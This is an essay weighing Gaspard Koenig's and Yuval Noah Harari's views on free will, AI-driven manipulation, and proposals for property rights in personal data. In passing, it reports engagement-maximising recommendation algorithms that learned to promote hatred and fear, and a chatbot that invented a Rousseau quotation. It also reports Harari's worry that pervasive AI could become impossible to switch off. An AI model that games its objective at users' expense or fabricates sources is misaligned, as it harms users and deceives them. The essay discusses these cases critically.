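Harari published an essay, "The myth of freedom", in *The Guardian* in September 2018. It often reads like a reply to Koenig's book, which came out a year later. The Forward's *Yuval Noah Harari Thinks We Should Challenge Liberal Myths* quotes the essay's central claim, "Humans certainly have a will – but it isn't free." Harari imagines someone who clicks on a headline about a crime by immigrants while a neighbour clicks on one about Donald Trump preparing a nuclear strike. Both stories are fake, and both people feel they clicked of their own free will.

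Harari concludes that "the easiest people to manipulate will be those who believe in free will". He argues that they don't look for outside influence because they are sure nobody can reach the source of their choices. He recommends self-knowledge, and thinks people who stop believing in free will may become less obsessed with their desires and more curious about where their thoughts come from.

Coyne finds the fear far-fetched, but one of his readers posted a passage underneath by the psychologist John Bargh that gives it some support. Bargh cites 1994 research by Tim Wilson and Nancy Brekke, which found that people worry little about attempts to influence them because they think they are in control. For example, they don't believe that negative campaign adverts affect them, so they do nothing to resist the adverts. This is evidence that overconfidence is risky, which is not quite Harari's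 claim, since a convinced determinist can also believe that adverts work only on other people.

Harari tells people to look for the causes of their desires and to act on what they find, which is nearly what Koenig means by *arbitre libre*. Both also prefer liberal democracy. Harari told The Forward that he would "definitely go for" it over the regimes emerging in Hungary, Turkey and Russia, and that his complaint was liberalism's naive faith in free will.

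They still disagree about whether to call the result freedom, and this matters because the authority of voters and customers rests on a myth if Harari is right, but on an ability people really have, though some use it more than others, if Koenig is right. Harari's own conduct is a point in Koenig's favour, because he weighed a worry against a conviction and then acted, as Koenig describes. He was anxious about publishing his criticism of liberalism, but he writes that he "chose free discussion over self-censorship" because he believes in liberal democracy.

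### Can somebody steer the reflection?

In Los Angeles, Koenig visited John Gaughan, an illusionist who had rebuilt an eighteenth-century hoax, a chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. Gaughan told him that simple tricks easily divert an audience's attention, but that children are harder to fool. When the magician points to a dove flying off to the right, the child keeps looking left. Koenig concluded that he should approach AI as that child approaches the magic trick. But people can reflect only on what they have noticed, so whoever directs their attention influences their judgement before they start to reflect.

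Reflection does not reliably protect people from persuasion. In experiments with chatbots, open argument has changed people's views far more than covert pressure has. People lose no freedom by changing their minds for a good reason, but an AI could present only the good reasons that suit the company behind it. A listener who thought them through honestly would still reach the conclusion the company wanted. Koenig's test should therefore also require people to ask who is supplying the reasons and to check them with somebody who has nothing to gain.

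Upbringing is a harder problem. A woman who has followed an algorithm's recommendations since she was two might reflect on her tastes and approve of them all. She would pass Koenig's test, yet the algorithm may have shaped the standards by which she judges. Koenig could say that *arbitre libre* also depends on how a person learned to judge, which would fit his worry about children whom algorithms manipulate from an early age. Freedom would then be a matter of degree and depend partly on childhood, which nobody chooses. A compatibilist can accept this, although it concedes something to Harari.

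### Who has the time

Enjalbert reports that *arbitre libre* requires time, money and skills, because the choices never stop. Koenig adds legal and technical conditions, such as ownership of one's data. Unlike a writer, who can switch off his phone all morning, a delivery rider whose orders arrive by phone loses pay by turning off notifications or geolocation.

The willingness to resist may be more evenly spread than the means to do so. Koenig told Napreenko that, while campaigning politically in France for a year, he found a healthy distrust of central authority among workers and middle-class people, who understood that liking and clicking on things was beneath their dignity. He said they were irritated by what politicians and business leaders told them technology would do for them, but had no political framework for that irritation.

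Koenig would do better to base liberal rights on the capacity for reflection, which nearly all adults have, than on how much people reflect. Otherwise people with more free time would deserve more rights, which no liberal could accept. Freedom of speech, similarly, does not depend on having something interesting to say. Reflection also takes less time when people make standing decisions. For example, a reader who spends an hour drawing up a list of books has dealt with months of recommendations.

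### Choices that others can predict

At a Facebook laboratory early in his journey, Koenig watched a researcher trying to make software predict, from a single picture of a street, whether a car would pull away or a child would drop a ball. Koenig instinctively stepped back, perhaps afraid of seeing a line of code that described his own behaviour.

Koenig's theory gives him no reason to fear accurate prediction. Friends can predict that an honest woman will return a lost wallet, and nobody thinks the decision is any less hers. She is predictable because she has values she would stand by if asked. Accurate prediction alone would not take away people's choices, even if a machine predicted them far better than today's models do.

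The danger is in how the prediction's owner uses it. A shop can arrange its pages to make the purchase it expects the easiest one. If it showed customers the forecast, they could take it into account, and some would buy something else just to defy the prediction. A shop that keeps the forecast secret avoids this, and its customers cannot examine one of the causes acting on them.

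## Whether the outcome is inevitable, and what Koenig would do to prevent it

Koenig thinks the end of the individual is avoidable because societies decide what to do with their inventions. He told Napreenko that Elon Musk, who welcomes new technology, and the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who feared it, both wrongly assumed that technology brings its own politics.

Koenig takes his historical evidence from *The Dawn of Everything*, by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow. In a November 2024 lecture, *Nature et liberté en 2050*, he cites their finding that early societies responded very differently to the first farming tools. Some communities adopted the plough, some refused it, some later gave it up, and some used it for only six months of the year. His modern example is human cloning, which a broad consensus rejects.

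So refusal is possible, but neither example is much like AI. A company that refuses AI may lose customers to one that uses it, while a country is at no disadvantage for having no human clones. Farming also eventually spread over most of the world, despite the early variety.

The internet is a closer precedent. Drawing on the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Koenig recalls that many people in technology in the 1990s wanted an open network that was free to use. Companies then paid for it with targeted advertising, which gave them a reason to collect data and hold people's attention. Nothing in the cables or the software required this, which is what Koenig means when he says that technology is neutral but its commercial uses are not.

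### Tool or agent

In *Homo Deus*, Harari compared AI with trains and electricity, which served dictatorships and democracies alike. He gave up that comparison in *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview by Gardels about the book, he argued that people who own a printing press decide what to print, but an AI can make such decisions itself: "It's not a tool. It's an agent." He made the same argument at Davos in January 2026, according to The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026).

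Harari's main example is social media. Companies set their algorithms to maximize engagement, and through trial and error the algorithms came to promote hatred and fear, which kept users most engaged. Nobody at Facebook or YouTube had asked for this. Koenig could use the same example, because the companies chose that goal to sell advertising and could have chosen another. But he couldn't say that choosing the goal is enough to control the outcome, because the companies didn't expect this result.

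AI systems now work as agents on long tasks, so they decide more of how the work is done. Suppose a manager tells a team of AI agents to cut a company's costs, and they spend several days choosing which suppliers to drop and which contracts to renegotiate. Koenig would point out that a human still chose the goal. But the agents made nearly all the other decisions, so "neutral tool" no longer describes their role well once the goal is set.

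Harari also doubts that anyone could switch AI off once it is everywhere. He expects "AI bureaucrats", rather than rebellious robots, to spread through banks, hospitals, schools and armies. They would draw their power from the system around them, like a tax lawyer who is formidable inside the legal system but would be helpless on the savannah. Even if a company can shut down one faulty model, nobody can shut down every hospital that depends on such models. This is close to Koenig's turnstile society, and it suggests that his political choice becomes harder the longer people put it off.

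Even so, Harari told Gardels that "Nothing is deterministic." In May 2026 he told Klein (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*, that nobody could simply stop the development of AI, and proposed that countries refuse by law to recognise AIs as legal persons. American law already treats companies as persons, but humans make their decisions. An AI with the same status could open a bank account, hire staff and give money to politicians, with no human answerable for any of it. Harari acknowledged that a country such as Qatar, with plenty of money and energy but few citizens, might weaken the proposal by welcoming millions of AI-run companies that then trade everywhere else.

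By 2026, both men wanted laws, but they differed over how much laws could do. Koenig thinks they can decide how far AI gets into people's lives, whereas Harari takes a "hybrid society" of humans and AIs for granted and wants to settle its terms.

### What refusal costs

Koenig admits that his proposals would make the economy less efficient. In an industrial economy, competition made companies more efficient. He told Napreenko that AI reverses this, because one system with everybody's data works better than ten systems with a tenth of the data each. China therefore lets a few giant companies draw on a "data lake" covering the whole population. Koenig expected Google to become less efficient if it lost the American government's lawsuit accusing it of abusing its monopoly. He thinks people have to decide whether they value efficiency or freedom more.

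Harari gave Gardels a similar argument. Soviet planning failed partly because no office could process so much information, but AI improves with more information, so central control might now have the advantage. But he also said that a central AI will make mistakes too, and that a dictatorship has no free press, independent courts or opposition to correct them. That would help Koenig's case, because if Harari is right, freedom may be less efficient from year to year but still the better choice over several decades.

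Koenig visited the three powers he compares: China, the United States and Europe. In China, he says, engineers at the internet company Alibaba give the police data and see nothing wrong with it. He also says the optimism there is so contagious that Europeans living in the country start to praise face-recognition cameras in schools. In the United States, private companies hold the data. Europe relies on individual rights, though he points out that France approved "smart" surveillance cameras for the Olympic Games.

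He explains the contrast by going back to Confucius, who advised rulers on harmony, and Socrates, who defied authority. This explanation fits badly with his thesis, because if ancient philosophers determine how a country uses AI, its citizens have less choice than he says. His observation that China limits children's time on TikTok at home but not abroad supports his thesis better, since it shows that a government that embraces AI can evidently still refuse particular uses of it.

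Europe's recent record supports both men. As the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people took effect in December 2026. Koenig can count this as a society deliberately refusing a use of AI. But according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These include systems that help decide whom to hire and who gets a loan, which are choices Koenig fears people will give up. Nudification, like cloning, was easy to refuse because hardly any employer or bank gains from it, whereas the postponed rules on hiring software cost businesses money.

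### What owning data would mean

Koenig's main legal remedy is a property right in personal data. GenerationLibre set it out in *My data are mine* (Léger, Landreau and colleagues, 2018), for which Koenig wrote the introduction. He calls the present arrangement the "Softian bargain", after software and Faust. People get free services in return for their data, on terms they can't negotiate or realistically read. He cites an estimate that the average American accepts nearly 1,500 such contracts a year, which would take 76 days to read. The law protects a company's database as intellectual property but gives people no property right in the data they supplied.

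Koenig sees three ways to prevent this outcome. The state could take over people's data, which he thinks would give it far too much power. It could give people rights over how others use their data, as the European Union does in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. Or it could make people the owners of their data, which Koenig wants in addition to those rights.

An owner in Roman law may use a thing, draw income from it, and dispose of it or destroy it. Applying these rights to data would let each person put together a data portfolio. In a public debate (Bellanger and Koenig 2018, *Données personnelles*), Koenig gave the example of someone who might give health data to researchers for free, keep location data private and sell shopping data. Owners could also lease their data or leave it to their heirs.

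Few people would want to negotiate with Facebook themselves, so Koenig expects intermediaries to do it for them. These would work like the societies that collect royalties for songwriters, negotiating a bulk price and passing on each member's share. "Smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically, would handle the many small payments.

Koenig's favourite illustration is Waze, a navigation app that works out where traffic jams are from its users' locations. *Kœnig-Solly : à qui appartiennent nos data ?* (Durand-Parenti, Grallet and Parrino, 2018) records his debate with Laurent Solly, then Facebook's director for southern Europe. Koenig says there that he uses Waze only occasionally and would rather pay for it and keep his location private. A lorry driver, who is on the road all day and supplies much more valuable data, could demand payment, but Waze currently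 offers them both the same deal.

People would probably earn little from their data. *Aux data, citoyens !* (Leger and Bentata 2019), GenerationLibre's second report on the subject, puts Facebook's advertising revenue at 32 euros a year per European user. If Facebook handed over all of it, each user would get about nine cents a day. Koenig prefers to quote a forecast that Europeans' personal data would be worth a trillion euros by 2020, or roughly 2,000 euros per EU resident. That forecast covers the whole economy, and most of the money would never reach the people who supplied the data. But if Facebook's advertising brings in only 32 euros a year per user, a paid, private version might not cost very much, which helps Koenig's case.

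### Can data belong to one person?

Pierre Bellanger, the founder of the French radio station Skyrock, once held views close to Koenig's. He changed his mind because he came to think that almost all data concern more than one person. An address book contains other people's addresses, and a genome reveals a good deal about its owner's relatives. Bellanger compares data to a ball of wool, which unravels when somebody pulls on an end, whereas people imagine their data as a bag of marbles, from which they can take one and leave the rest.

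Koenig replies that technology will be able to divide up shared data. Face recognition, for example, could let each person in a group photo decide whether to be identifiable. This may work for photos and address books, but it does not answer Bellanger's best example. Suppose volunteers give researchers their supermarket receipts and medical records, and the researchers find that a certain shopping pattern predicts colon cancer. An insurer can then charge more to a stranger who shops that way. The stranger contributed nothing to the study, so they have no share of its data. Owning their own receipts would help only if they could withhold them from the insurer, and the insurer might treat a refusal as a bad sign.

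Bellanger also predicts that a market would end in monopoly. He relies on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. Adding one user to a network of *n* users raises its value by (*n* + 1)² − *n*² = 2*n* + 1. A network of a million users would gain 2,000,001 units of value and a network of a thousand only 2,001, so the larger one could bid about a thousand times as much for a new user.

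The argument does not fully support the conclusion. Metcalfe's law is about connections between users, and each addition of data usually improves a prediction less than the one before. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, removing four fifths of an interview barely reduced accuracy. Koenig expects competition rather than monopoly, because owners could take their data away from a giant and offer them to a rival. That only works if people license their data, because they can't withdraw data they have sold outright. Koenig leans towards licences modelled on copyright, although he calls the details an open question.

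Licences bring back a practical problem, because European law requires consent for a specific purpose. Every resale or new use might need a new agreement, so people would face more requests with each buyer. When the GDPR produced a wave of new terms in 2018, Bellanger asked people what they did with them, and they said they clicked OK and went to the site.

### Kidneys, plasma and lorry drivers

French authorities objected to data ownership on principle. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government and is France's highest administrative court, rejected it in 2014 because it would mean abandoning an approach based on protecting individuals. The president of the CNIL, the data protection authority, told Koenig that people would end up selling their kidneys.

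Koenig answers that companies already make money from personal data, so the authorities ought to ban Facebook if they think such data should not be traded. He accepts that nobody could sell certain rights, such as the right to have data deleted, or the power to consent, and quotes John Stuart Mill's view that people cannot sell themselves into slavery. He also appeals to John Locke's idea that people own themselves and therefore what comes from them. In 1990 California's Supreme Court ruled that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, did not own the cells that his doctors had taken from his body and developed into a valuable cell line. Koenig thinks the arguments against data ownership are the same as those used against Moore.

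His introduction to *My data are mine* also defends the proposal by comparing data to ideas, which come from a person but are separate enough to own and sell. This is a safer answer to the CNIL than the appeal to Locke, which leaves him open to the remark about kidneys.

Julien Aubert, a member of parliament who attended the debate with Bellanger, thought Koenig was confusing private property with private life. A tenant doesn't own the flat but still has privacy there, because the landlord may not walk in uninvited. Koenig agreed that the two are distinct, and the minimum set of rights he would bar people from selling protects privacy. Ownership mainly adds payment and more bargaining power over terms.

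Solly objected that the scheme was unworkable, at least for the next fifty years, because nobody knew which data to trade, at what quality or across which borders. Koenig replied that people had told Mark Zuckerberg the same about Facebook. That comparison is weak, since many other projects that sounded impossible were. Solly also thought that people who sold their data would lose control of them, whereas Facebook's users could leave and delete theirs. He had an obvious interest in the matter, but he was right about outright sales.

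He then raised inequality, because some people would manage their data well and others would not. Koenig answered with the lorry driver, whose data are worth more than those of many richer people. But this shows only that poorer people might earn something. They would also find it harder to refuse the money, so privacy could become something the better-off keep. Koenig answers this with another of his proposals, a universal basic income. Data ownership is therefore a fair way to protect privacy only if this second large reform also succeeds.

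### Would a market protect judgement?

By 2018, Harari had also taken up data ownership. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, which The Alternative UK quotes in *Harari*, he asked, "How do you regulate the ownership of data?" He called this a big question for scientists, lawyers, philosophers and even poets. He doubted that nationalisation was the answer, and urged readers to keep too much data from ending up in too few hands. He did not propose that people sell their own data. He expected them to find it hard to withhold data once their health depended on the network.

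Data ownership would serve *arbitre libre* quite well for someone who refuses to sell. With a data portfolio, as with the reader's list of books, a person decides in advance what an algorithm may work from. Koenig told Clément (2020), in *Gaspard Koenig : quel avenir pour le libéralisme après la crise ?*, that he wanted everyone to have complete freedom to stay anonymous. In the same interview he defended StopCovid, the French government's contact-tracing app, because it would be voluntary and anonymous and its code would be public. He found it absurd to complain about the app on Facebook.

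Someone who sells their data is in a different position, because a shop that buys a customer's purchase history can steer that customer just as well as one that took it for free. The sale gives the customer some money but doesn't improve their judgement. Leger and Bentata cite a survey in which 62 percent of Europeans worried about not fully controlling the information they gave online, yet people routinely give it away. The two economists blame the absence of a price, which leaves people unable to tell what they are giving up. A price might make people more careful, but it would also give them a new reason to hand over their data.

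Koenig told defenders of the Conseil d'État that individuals are the best judges of how to use their property, whatever their education. A year later, in *La fin de l'individu*, he doubted that every unforced act is free. If an algorithm can produce a customer's reasons for buying, it can also produce a user's reasons for selling data. By 2023 he was proposing to keep under-16s off social networks, so he accepts protection for some people.

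Aubert's most damaging objection is that a lorry driver who sells his data to Waze may find out years later that they helped to train the AI that replaced him. Koenig replied to Aubert's suggestion that nobody should own data, but not to this objection. Refusing to sell would achieve little if thousands of other drivers sold. A union of drivers might do better by licensing the data for traffic forecasts and forbidding their use in driverless lorries. Koenig once mentioned in passing a great union of "producer-consumers", which may matter more to his plan than the individual seller.

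Ownership would give people a legal right to block the flow of their data, which is the worst sin in dataism, and payment if they let it flow. The unsigned summary of *My data are mine* recommends the scheme as a new model for "the age of dataism". The phrase fits, because the reform accepts the data economy and tries to improve its terms.

### Koenig since 2023

Koenig's remarks on AI in 2023 were mostly about reliability. While writing a book on philosophers and the soil, he asked ChatGPT for philosophical remarks about compost and got a quotation attributed to the fourth book of Rousseau's *Emile*. He read the whole volume without finding it. When he complained, ChatGPT apologised, and he concluded that it was the opposite of Wikipedia because it offered knowledge without sources. This objection is weaker now that some chatbots search the web and link to what they find, though readers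 still have to open the links to check the claims.

By his November 2024 lecture, AI had become a side issue for Koenig. He called ecology the major subject of the age and said that drones and AI could help farmers, but that the central solution was to farm in ways that keep the soil alive. He still denied that technology determines history. As an example, he said that French railways had fitted train toilets with sensor-operated taps that nobody could get to work, and that an engineer then improved them by going back to a pedal.

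Koenig had also given up politics. He told his audience that he had spent ten years running a think tank whose policies no one adopted, then tried and failed to launch a party. He now writes novels about the four elements. The second, *Aqua* (2026), is about a civil servant who wants to modernise a village's water supply and a grocer who defends the old spring.

The think tank has continued to argue for data ownership without Koenig. In May 2026 Génération Libre (2026) called for a right of property in personal data in the French Civil Code. Its argument, in a paper by Grégory Lenne, is mostly about security. Organisations in France now report 24 data leaks a day to the CNIL, and any fines go to the state rather than the victims. If people owned their data, they could claim compensation for leaks, which would give companies a reason to protect it. This case is easier to make than Koenig's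 because it does not depend on people becoming better judges of their own choices.

Koenig now has doubts about absolute property. Locke argued that a man who picks an apple owns it because he has mixed his labour with it. Koenig objected in his lecture that bees pollinated the tree and worms fed its roots, so the picker's claim cannot be complete, and he denied that landowners have a full right to destroy their land. He was talking about nature, but Bellanger had made much the same argument about data in 2018, saying that friends, relatives and strangers all contribute to a person's data. Koenig replied then that people can pool only what they already own. In 2024 he praised Spanish farmers who had shared scarce irrigation water for a thousand years under rules they made and revised together. If he applied that example to data, he would be much closer to Bellanger's position.
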